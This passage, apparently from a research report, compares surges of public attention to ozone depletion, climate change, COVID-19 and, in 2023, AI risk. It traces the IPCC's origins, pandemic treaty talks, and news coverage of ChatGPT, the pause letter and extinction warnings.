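Richard Benedick recalled in 2005 that he had also recommended a panel in the summer of 1987, while preparing for the final ozone talks, because he thought a larger and more official group would be more credible. Some officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported him because they expected governments to gain more control over the science. Environmental groups feared that this control would lead to political interference. His memory of these motives fits Agrawala's account, but WMO had asked for an intergovernmental body by early June 1987, so Benedick was probably backing a plan already under way.

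The Toronto conference called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, but the target was not binding. Michael Oppenheimer, an environmental scientist who testified alongside Hansen, later wrote that the conference had helped prompt the creation of the IPCC. Agrawala rejects this, and the letter of 25 March supports him, because it shows the panel already had its name three months before the conference.

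### What the attention could have changed

The surge came too late to cause the decision to set up the IPCC, but it could have affected what the panel did. In 1987 WMO asked for an assessment of the size, timing and impact of climate change, but did not mention what governments might do about it. WMO and UNEP added policy responses in the summer of 1988, when they drafted the panel's terms of reference. A few weeks before the first session, Malta proposed a UN resolution asking the panel to consider what a climate convention might contain. The timing makes the influence of public attention plausible. However, Agrawala attributes the wider remit to the preferences of particular officials, and nobody seems to have shown that they were responding to the news.

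The effect on American politicians is easier to see. Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills. In August 1988 George Bush, who was running for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to host an international conference on the environment. The Global Change Research Act of November 1990 requires the government to coordinate research on changes in the global environment and to give Congress a scientific assessment at least every four years. The act mainly gave a firmer legal basis to a research programme that had already begun in 1989 as a presidential initiative, and it did not limit emissions.

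UNEP called for a climate convention in a planning document in 1985, before the surge, but there was no draft, no date and no group of governments pushing for it, as there had been for ozone. The window view predicts that a stalled proposal like this will revive after a surge, and a bibliography from Open Philanthropy records the view that the heat and drought of 1988 "catalyzed the will for action". However, governments took another four years to sign. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, gave much of the credit to the IPCC, because taking part in it had taught government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate, which supports the preparation view. Attention may well have made the convention happen sooner, but it probably couldn't have produced one without the IPCC.

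More than 150 countries signed the convention, agreeing to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and to try to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Few countries kept this pledge, which O'Donnell (2000), in *Of loaded dice and heated arguments*, calls symbolic because the convention set no binding targets or penalties.

### The opposition

The attention also alerted people who disliked where the subject was heading. In 1988 the White House budget office had let Hansen's testimony through with few changes. In May 1989 it tried to add a paragraph to his next testimony telling senators not to treat his results as "reliable predictions". Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, describes how he tipped off Senator Al Gore, who was chairing the hearing, and how the story reached the front page of the *New York Times* and led the evening news. By then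 Bush was president, and his chief of staff, John Sununu, opposed a climate convention because he feared that opponents of economic growth would use it to impose controls. Sununu told American delegates to a meeting in Geneva that month to commit to nothing. Hansen is not a neutral witness here, but he credits Sununu with a strong environmental record as governor of New Hampshire.

The opposition had also prepared. Conservatives had been founding think tanks to fight government regulation since the 1970s, and fossil fuel companies had noticed the greenhouse effect by the early 1980s. They became much more active after 1988. Coal, oil and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to lobby against limits on emissions. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) analysed the conservative movement's counter-claims, which were that the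 evidence was weak, that warming might be beneficial and that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good.

A few scientists also became well known as sceptics, including Patrick Michaels, Fred Singer, Robert Balling and Richard Lindzen. O'Donnell quotes a journalist who thought their main motive was indignation, although they had also received lecture fees and consultancy work from the coal industry and other businesses. Some of their opponents said the sceptics kept other scientists honest, while others accused them of spreading disinformation.

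Benedick puts part of the blame on environmental groups. He thinks some of them exaggerated the danger after the hot summer, which provoked industry and left the public apathetic when disaster did not soon follow. The effect on the public is plausible, but I doubt that exaggeration is what provoked industry. By his own account, ozone campaigners had mostly avoided talk of apocalypse, and CFC makers had fought them for years anyway.

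The division between the parties grew slowly. Under Reagan, people's views on environmental regulation were already a good guide to whether they expected global warming. Yet Chafee, who held the 1986 hearing, was a Republican, and so was Bush. As late as July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which rejected any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Partisanship therefore can't be the main reason binding limits on greenhouse gases took so long.

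### Why ozone got binding limits first

Governments went from a framework treaty on ozone to binding cuts in two and a half years. The same step on climate took five and a half years, from the Rio convention to the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which the United States never ratified.

One explanation is that the public could understand the ozone problem. Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, argued that people could grasp it through simple metaphors they already knew from popular culture. Most of us can picture a shield with a hole in it. Ungar also argued that ozone produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete danger in everyday life. Sunlight that might cause skin cancer is such a danger, while scientists usually described global warming as a problem for the middle or end of the next century.

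This partly conflicts with Ungar's earlier article, in which he argued that the drought of 1988 caused just such a scare about global warming. He could reply that the drought ended, whereas the hole came back every spring. The image lasted. In March 2006, when the ozone problem was well on the way to a solution, a Gallup poll found that 68 per cent of Americans worried at least a fair amount about the ozone layer, compared with 62 per cent about global warming.

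In his doctoral dissertation, *Good press, bad press*, which includes the Gallup figures, Howland (2006) compared how American reporters covered ozone depletion and climate change. He coded 1,076 stories published by the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and United Press International from October 1980 to the end of 2004. He recorded whether each argument supported or opposed the aims of the Montreal or Kyoto Protocol, what kind of argument it was and who was involved.

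| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Articles coded | 308 | 768 |
| Arguments supporting the treaty | 75% | 63% |
| Economic arguments | 15% | 21% |
| Scientists' share of the groups linked to arguments | 45% | 26% |
| US government's share | 23% | 30% |

Howland concluded that the arguments in press coverage had paralleled the fate of each treaty. Coverage was most supportive of the Montreal Protocol in the years when governments adopted or strengthened it, while climate coverage remained divided and often focused on uncertainty. This parallel can't show that the coverage caused the outcomes. Reporters quote officials, and the US government on balance backed the Montreal Protocol and opposed Kyoto, so favourable coverage may have resulted partly from government support.

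His figures are clearer evidence against the idea that ozone succeeded by getting more attention. After allowing for duplicates, he found 343 articles on ozone and nearly 14,800 on climate, about forty times as many. In both cases the economic arguments were split almost evenly for and against the treaty, but objections about the cost to the United States itself were nearly three times as common in the climate stories.

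This fits the economic explanation that CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels. Agrawala points out that a serious response to climate change might mean restructuring the energy industries central to most economies. In September 1986, before formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Coal and oil companies had no comparable reason to accept them. The public was also reluctant to pay, as in Downs's third stage. In another poll from March 2006, 68 per cent of Americans wanted the government to do more about global warming, but only 19 per cent supported taxing electricity to reduce its use, and 31 per cent supported taxing petrol.

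Replacing CFCs may look easy only in hindsight. Benedick told the Senate that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that companies found substitutes quickly because the treaty made the search profitable. A strict climate treaty might have done the same for clean energy. But CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products containing them, and a few chemical companies made most of the supply, whereas nearly everyone bought fossil fuels.

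The history of the ozone treaty allows a rough test of the economic explanation, because the public image stayed much the same while the cost of replacing each chemical varied. The spray-can bans of the 1970s, which spared refrigerators, fit that explanation. So does the US government's attempt in 2003 to loosen the treaty's restrictions on methyl bromide, a pesticide that American farmers said they still needed. The government had championed the treaty, and the hole was still easy to picture, but it tried to weaken the rules once they became expensive for a particular group.

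The Kigali Amendment of 2016 also tests this idea, because it sets binding limits on refrigerants to address warming, a danger supposedly too remote and abstract for the public to grasp. Manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses of these refrigerants. Governments could also rely on the ozone treaty's expert panels and fund, so cost may not fully explain why they agreed. But they have agreed to nothing as strict for coal or oil.

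## COVID-19, 2020: attention when the harm arrives

China reported its first death from COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, seven weeks before the first reported American death. Americans' interest in the disease fell for much of that time.

Unlike the dangers in the three earlier cases, COVID-19 was already killing people when it reached the front pages, so it should show how much visible harm affects a surge of attention. The harm had surprisingly little effect while it was on another continent, but a great deal once it was close.

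### From Wuhan to a pandemic

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed pneumonia patients who were not responding to the usual treatment. The city's health commission announced 27 unexplained cases on 31 December, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of them the same day. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January, and the virus's genetic sequence was public by 11 January, according to The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO's member states.

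It was still unclear whether the virus spread between people. WHO warned that it might, but on 14 January it also passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no such spread, according to the chronology in *COVID-19 predictability in the United States using Google Trends time series*. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people, and Wuhan locked down three days later. The panel's main report gives 830 cases and 25 deaths by then, while its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 and 17. Official counts were rising so fast that the two sets of figures may have been taken only a day apart.

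WHO's highest alert is a "public health emergency of international concern". Its expert committee was divided over whether to recommend declaring one on 22–23 January, but did so on 30 January, and the director-general declared it that day. By then, countries outside China had found only 98 cases. Italy recorded its first death on 21 February. By 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases.

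Two studies used search data to measure how closely people followed the pandemic. *Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2020) tracked searches in 12 countries, using the Chinese search engine Baidu for China and Google for the rest. *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States* (Husain, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) examined American searches in more detail. Google publishes an index rather than the number of searches, and the busiest day in the chosen place and period scores 100.

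| Date | Event | Searches for "coronavirus" |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases | Baidu's index jumps to 127,336, then falls to 30,504 the next day |
| 20–25 January | China confirms spread between people; Wuhan locks down | Baidu's index passes 3 million; slight rise elsewhere |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | Searches outside China start falling the next day |
| 1–21 February | Hundreds of cases on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship | US searches decline |
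| 21–23 February | Italy's first death; its cases jump from 11 to 123 | Searches outside China start to recover |
| 9–12 March | WHO says "pandemic"; the US restricts travel from Europe | US index rises to 99 |

### Why the emergency declaration moved so few people

Early searches in six mainly English-speaking countries peaked at about the time of WHO's declaration, according to *More effective strategies are required to strengthen public awareness of COVID-19*. But the peak was small, and in the United States the search index stayed below 12 throughout January and most of February.

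WHO's message was partly reassuring. The committee believed it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries took strong measures, according to the Health Foundation's *WHO declares public health emergency of international concern* (2020), and it did not recommend travel restrictions. All 170 known deaths were in China. Many people also didn't realise that WHO had no higher level of alert. The panel describes a growing clamour in February for the word "pandemic", which the international rules neither use nor define. It called February "a lost month", in a passage quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

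Some Western governments acted at once, mainly at their borders. The United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. This may have encouraged people to think their government could keep the disease out.

Attention also depended on how close the harm was. Searches for masks and hand sanitiser rose in Europe and the United States only after the outbreak in Italy, and in India, Brazil and South Africa only in March. But in Japan, South Korea and Singapore they peaked around the end of January, and Hou and colleagues found that they followed new cases in China more closely than local ones. Harm abroad was evidently enough to alarm people there. Memories of SARS, a related disease that spread from China in 2003, are a likely reason, but these countries are also close to China, and many of their people were already used to wearing masks.

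Husain and colleagues calculated that the index took 52 days from the first American case to pass 90. It took 24 days in Italy and fewer than 15 in Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong. Interest in the three Asian places was therefore near its maximum several weeks earlier than in the United States. The index compares each place with its own busiest day, so these figures don't show that people in Singapore were more interested than Americans.

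*Evidence from internet search data shows information-seeking responses to news* (Bento, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared daily searches in every American state before and after it announced its first case, to measure the effect of a local case. Searches for "coronavirus" rose by about 36 per cent the next day and returned to their baseline within two weeks. Searches for hand sanitiser rose by a similar amount and stayed high. The method removes changes common to the whole country, so a return to the baseline doesn't mean that people had lost interest in the disease.

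National attention was at least eight times as high in mid-March as it had been for most of February. The extra 36 per cent from a first local case therefore explains only a little of that surge. Most of it must have come from events that people across the country heard about at the same time.

Several events drew attention to the virus on 11 March. The actor Tom Hanks announced that he had it, and the National Basketball Association (NBA) suspended its season after a player tested positive. Hanks and the NBA each drew more than ten million Google searches that day, while coronavirus symptoms drew about half as many. President Trump announced restrictions on travel from Europe that evening. WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic earlier the same day, so the search data can't isolate the effect of that word. WHO's director-general criticised "alarming levels of inaction" but said the new description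 didn't change WHO's assessment of the threat, according to its office for the Americas (PAHO 2020).

Polls suggest that WHO's use of the word "pandemic" explains little of the rise in worry. Gallup (2020) found that 36 per cent of Americans were worried in early February that they or a family member would be exposed to the virus, compared with 60 per cent in a poll from 2 to 13 March. Most of the March interviewing days came before WHO used the word. The February question began with a reminder that many people in Asia had died, which if anything should have raised the February figure.

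The same events raised worry much more among Democrats than among Republicans. The share who were worried rose from 26 to 73 per cent among Democrats, but only from 30 to 42 per cent among Republicans, whose confidence in the government's handling of the outbreak hardly changed. Even after a disease has arrived, people's alarm depends partly on whose information they trust.

A French study helps to explain why more news was not enough. For *Spread of awareness of COVID-19 between December 2019 and March 2020*, Blanc, Rothier Bautzer and colleagues (2024) asked 868 academic researchers when they had realised that COVID-19 was an important event in their lives. Half had realised this by 10 March, less than a week before President Macron announced a lockdown. Yet the television and radio news programmes in the study had given the disease about a fifth of their time since mid-January. The researchers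 had heard of it, but many thought of it as a problem for other people.

Government decisions were the most common prompt, named by 36 per cent of respondents, compared with 25 per cent for the media. The survey took place two years later, so some people may have attached their memories to famous dates. The respondents were also academics, who are not typical of the French public, though they might notice foreign news sooner than most.

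Newspapers also responded to nearby or fast-growing harm. Ng and Tan (2022), in *Media attention toward COVID-19 across 18 countries*, counted words such as "virus" and "epidemic" in English-language news. The frequency of these words rose from 100 per million in October 2019 to 5,500 per million in April 2020. Coverage was heavier where new cases and deaths were growing faster, but total cases or deaths to date had no clear effect.

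Forecasts still mattered in March. On 16 March a group led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London projected that the disease would kill about 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to stop it. The same day, the British government told people to avoid unnecessary contact. Sagan's nuclear winter calculation was also frightening, but ministers in 2020 could compare Ferguson's projection with what was happening in Italian hospitals.

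### What was ready before 2020

The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO. Governments had been redrafting them for a decade when SARS killed 774 people in 2003. The Independent Panel credits that epidemic with pushing them to finish quickly, and the new version took effect in 2007. As with the Montreal Protocol, a sudden surge of attention probably helped to complete work already under way.

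The regulations had serious weaknesses. The Independent Panel thought their confidentiality and verification requirements were too slow for a virus that could cross the world in hours. Countries also had to assess their own readiness, and gave themselves an average of 64 out of 100. The United States ranked first in a separate academic index of preparedness, but such rankings did not predict which countries would contain the virus. Part of the evidence is a comparison of reported deaths, which may make well-prepared countries look worse if they counted deaths more completely. Even so, the index had an important gap, since it gave the United States the highest overall score despite scoring it zero for public confidence in government.

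Vaccine research was better prepared. Governments and foundations had launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to pay for vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. It started with $460 million. On 23 January 2020, the day Wuhan locked down, CEPI announced funding for three coronavirus vaccine projects, including one by the American company Moderna. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, five days after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

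These scientists did not need a surge of public attention to begin, but producing vaccines for whole populations probably did require one. The American government alone committed more than $10 billion to production during 2020, and Congress would probably not have approved such a sum in January.

Governments had also received many warnings. Eleven high-level panels and commissions had published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since 2011, and governments had carried out few of their recommendations. In September 2019 a monitoring board set up by WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. This is a problem for the preparation view, because experts largely agreed and had an international organisation and a set of binding rules, but they couldn't get governments to pay for what they recommended.

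### Emergency measures and lasting institutions

Most government measures in 2020 were temporary. Governments closed schools and businesses, paid wages and bought vaccines in advance. COVAX, an international scheme that supplied nearly two billion vaccine doses, mostly to poorer countries, closed at the end of 2023. Ending such measures does not show neglect, because they were meant for an emergency that had passed.

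The institutions meant to last came later, when governments had begun to think about the next pandemic.

| Institution | Start | Powers | Money | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority | September 2021 | Buys and stockpiles vaccines, drugs and equipment; part of the European Commission | €6 billion planned for 2022–27 | The EU health programme that supplies much of its money lost €1 billion in 2024 |
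| Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank | September 2022 | Gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and staff | $885 million awarded in its first two rounds | Raised about half of the $2 billion it sought in 2024 |
| US Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | Created by Congress in December 2022; opened in 2023 | Advises the president and coordinates federal agencies | Small White House office, with no grants to give | Had almost no staff by mid-2025 |
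| Amended International Health Regulations | Adopted June 2024 | Add a higher alarm, the "pandemic emergency"; countries must name a national authority | A mechanism to coordinate funding, but no fixed sum | In force since September 2025; rejected by the United States |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted May 2025 | Sets duties on prevention and on sharing vaccines; WHO cannot order lockdowns | No fixed contributions | Not yet open for signature |

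WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. It will open for signature only after governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, according to PAHO, and will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

The annex concerns a bargain between countries where new diseases may appear and countries with large drug companies. Laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. Many poorer countries want firm guarantees before they share anything, because they waited months for vaccines in 2021 while rich countries bought most of the supply. Richer countries worry that strict conditions would slow research or discourage companies from taking part.

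Negotiators could not settle these disagreements by the original deadline of May 2026, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the talks were calm and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, governments reaffirmed the new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

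The United States will not be part of this. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest funder. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. In August 2025 the American health department also began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

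### Whether the world fell back into neglect

Public health specialists often complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it is over. This idea is close to Downs's, and funding since 2020 largely supports it. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund's first two rounds of grants totaled less than a tenth of that annual amount. The American office kept its legal mandate but lost its staff, which is roughly what we would expect if attention fades.

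Governments kept negotiating after most people had stopped paying attention, though they could have abandoned the talks if they had lost interest. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023. Governments amended the International Health Regulations a year later and adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year after that.

The pandemic treaty is a fair answer to the claim that nothing survived the panic. But governments agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, days after scientists identified the Omicron variant, when the pandemic was still in the news. Officials worked out the terms over the following years. No comparable treaty negotiation was under way before 2020, whereas plans for the IPCC and for limits on CFCs predated the surges that people credit for them. The case that COVID-19 caused its treaty is therefore stronger than the case that the ozone hole led to limits on CFCs or that Hansen's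 testimony led to the IPCC.

They also put off one of the most politically risky terms. A government takes little risk in promising to cooperate, but a promise to give away scarce vaccines in the middle of a pandemic could make it unpopular at home, so it is not surprising that the annex is the part still missing. The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024) accepted that three years was a short time in international negotiations but called it "a dangerously long time" to leave "gaping holes" in the world's defences. Some of those holes remain more than two years later.

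Trump's order to leave WHO cited its handling of COVID-19 as a reason, so "neglect" is also the wrong word for what happened in the United States. The American government remembered the pandemic but drew a different lesson from it. COVID-19 damaged some institutions and created others, as Baumgartner and Jones would have expected. The United States may well be less prepared than it was in 2019, while countries that apply the amended regulations have somewhat better rules than they had then.

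Diplomats are still working on pandemic preparedness. In September 2026 the UN General Assembly looked likely to approve a declaration on the subject (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). That same month, one of the Pandemic Agreement's architects warned about the effect of further delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). National parliaments cannot start ratifying the agreement until governments adopt the annex, which would be more than seven years after the Wuhan lockdown even if it happens in May 2027.

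## AI, 2023: warnings, a product in public use and new state bodies

In 2023 AI researchers warned of a catastrophe that nobody had ever seen, as Sagan had when he warned of nuclear winter in 1983. Sagan's readers had to take his calculation on trust, but anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT. Because this popular product and a series of frightening warnings reached the public within six months of each other, it is unusually hard to tell which of them people were reacting to.

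### From a free preview to a warning of extinction

OpenAI did not treat the launch of ChatGPT as a major event. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview so that users could help find its faults, and warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and might follow harmful instructions. The announcement contained nothing about extinction. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice that the launch had happened. Others bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

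Google and the Chinese company Baidu responded to ChatGPT by quickly announcing chatbots of their own, and Microsoft began adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. OpenAI had been working on GPT-4 since before ChatGPT came out, so the new model was not a response to the chatbot's success.

| Date | Event |
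|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | Date printed on the letter calling for a pause |
| 24 April | Britain announces its Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton explains why he has left Google |
| 16 May | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies to the US Senate |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
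| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. Its signatories wanted a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which governments would impose if the companies refused, but no leading company paused. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, independent audits and legal liability for harm. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent signatories, added his name on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Most people heard of the letter only then, so its printed date is slightly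 misleading.

Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. He wrote that he had left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly (Neowin, *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023). He wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before expanding it further (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He had not signed the pause letter because he thought the Chinese would continue even if Americans stopped.

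The extinction statement avoided such disagreements by proposing no specific measures. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that a list of thirty possible measures would have diluted the message, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

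### What set off the surge

ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the surge of attention to AI risk in 2023. News coverage of AI rose at the end of November 2022, four months before the pause letter. Some people also drew alarming conclusions from the chatbot before Hinton or Bengio gave their warnings. On 18 February 2023 a Swedish newspaper published an opinion piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

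A popular AI product doesn't always cause fear of extinction. Programs that make pictures from written descriptions reached the public in the summer of 2022 and got plenty of coverage, but there was much less alarm than after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may have been more frightening because it could hold a conversation, or because far more people used it.

Famous people had been giving similar warnings for years before 2023, which makes it hard to credit the surge of attention to the eminent researchers who spoke out that year. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) traces the earlier warnings through the British press. In 2012 some tabloids described a new Cambridge research centre on existential risk as a centre for Terminator studies. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote in *The Independent* in 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines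 as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. The next year the businessman Elon Musk called AI our biggest existential threat. Nerlich's search of a news database found more than 2,000 English-language articles on AI and existential risk since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, but the subject became a major talking point only in 2023.

This looks much like Hansen's experience before the summer of 1988. The comparison is imperfect because the speakers changed as well as the circumstances. Most of the earlier warnings in Nerlich's survey came from physicists, philosophers and entrepreneurs, with a few exceptions, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, had helped to invent the technology. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) reported that such insiders' concerns were attracting particular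 attention. Hinton had also changed his mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people, and told one interviewer it could be only 20 years away, according to Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (2023).

A more cynical explanation is that the companies themselves frightened people. Altman told Congress in May that regulation was falling behind, and executives from three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement two weeks later (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender thought the companies were trying to look powerful and responsible while drawing attention away from biased systems, stolen data and wasted energy. Goudarzi asked why anyone who feared a technology so much would keep releasing it.

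Critics may be right about the executives' motives, but those motives hardly explain when the surge began. The executives' best-known warnings came in May, when ChatGPT had already been in the news for half a year. The companies probably influenced governments more than they influenced the public. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and announced the summit two weeks later.

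Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- If the product was the trigger, coverage of every AI topic, from homework to jobs, should have risen from December.
- If the researchers were, talk of extinction in particular should have jumped after 29 March and 1 May.
- If the companies were, officials' papers from the time should show ministers acting on what executives had told them.

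Both researchers and companies signed the extinction statement, so it does not help to tell the two groups apart. It also came too late to have created much of the concern, since the Center for AI Safety's press release about it cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future.

The most likely explanation combines the first two. ChatGPT brought AI into the news, and the researchers then directed part of that attention to the risk of human extinction. They were partly responding to the same products as everyone else, which is why the signatories of the pause letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

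### Danger in the news

A study of the wording of news articles gives some support to this account. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release with articles from the six months after. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. Removing duplicates and irrelevant pages left 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

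A computer program then labelled the sentences with "frames", which are standard types of situation that words bring to mind. The word "warn", for example, suggests a speaker, a topic and a message. Counting frames lets researchers find references to danger without listing every phrase a reporter might use. Ryazanov and colleagues selected the frames related to risk, crime, weapons and deception. Two people also read 200 sentences containing these frames from each period and judged what part AI played in them.

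| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source of danger (two readers) | 31% and 35% | 67.5% and 64% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (two readers) | 16% and 13% | 30.5% and 28% |

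Coverage therefore grew a little more than sixfold, although the study's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The rise in articles with a danger frame is probably due in part to more mentions of AI per article. The average rose from 8.8 before the release to 11.8 after it, which gave later articles more chances to include a danger frame. Danger frames also rose by about a quarter as a share of all frames, a measure that the number of mentions per article doesn't affect.

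The change in AI's role was much larger. Before ChatGPT, most sentences about danger were neutral or described AI as protecting people from other harms. Afterwards, about two-thirds described AI as the threat. Much of this increase concerned particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats also roughly doubled, but these weren't necessarily about extinction, so the study can't show how much attention went to catastrophic risk.

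The articles stop on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement, so the statement explains almost none of the shift. But the later period includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure. Frames about warning became three times as common, as one would expect if reporters were covering people who issued warnings. The published results combine all six months, so they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letter. If monthly counts showed that the language was already darker by January, ChatGPT would be the better explanation, while a jump at the end of March would favour the letter.

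The sample also leaves out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which charge readers but probably matter more to officials than the *Daily Mirror* does. Google's results may favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the growth.

### Who argued about extinction in Sweden

The debate in Swedish opinion pages was calmer. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined whether politicians or academics were leading it. A search of a newspaper archive covering January 2000 to October 2023 found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were actually about it. Three academics read them and recorded whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as racial bias in facial recognition, a long-term risk, such as human extinction, or no risk at all.

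Only 11 of the 74 pieces were about long-term risk, compared with 31 about short-term risk. The number of articles rose considerably from January 2023, but most of the growth in writing about risk concerned the short term. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and politicians wrote none. (The published totals for each type of author don't quite match the detailed figures, but none of the versions gives a politician a piece on long-term risk.)

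Computer scientists were no more likely than others to write about extinction. None of their 15 articles was about long-term risk, while one mathematician wrote four that were. The signatories in May 2023, by contrast, included some of the world's most cited computer scientists. Perhaps Swedish computer scientists were less worried, but with so few articles, the difference could also reflect who happened to enjoy writing for newspapers.

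Although Max Tegmark, the Swedish-born physicist who started the pause letter, sometimes appeared in Sweden's national media, Swedish politicians mostly did not discuss AI or wrote about it without mentioning danger. Swedish companies still got binding rules, because the European Union had been preparing them since before ChatGPT existed. Bruinsma and colleagues also concluded that the important decisions were being made at the European level. A country evidently does not need a surge of attention to AI at home to get an AI law, though attention elsewhere in Europe may have affected what the law contained.

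### What was ready before ChatGPT

Researchers had already written a fair amount about the dangers of AI by 2023. The pause letter's first footnote lists 12 works, 11 of them dated before 2023. They include *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Russell's *Human Compatible*, both about losing control of machines more capable than people.

The list also shows how divided the experts were. Its first entry is a paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Bender and Gebru both rejected the emphasis on extinction, and Gebru's institute replied to the letter by calling for action on harms that were already happening. Haas thought that politics tends to decide the matter when experts split into camps. By that standard, AI researchers were in a weaker position than ozone scientists had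 been by 1987.

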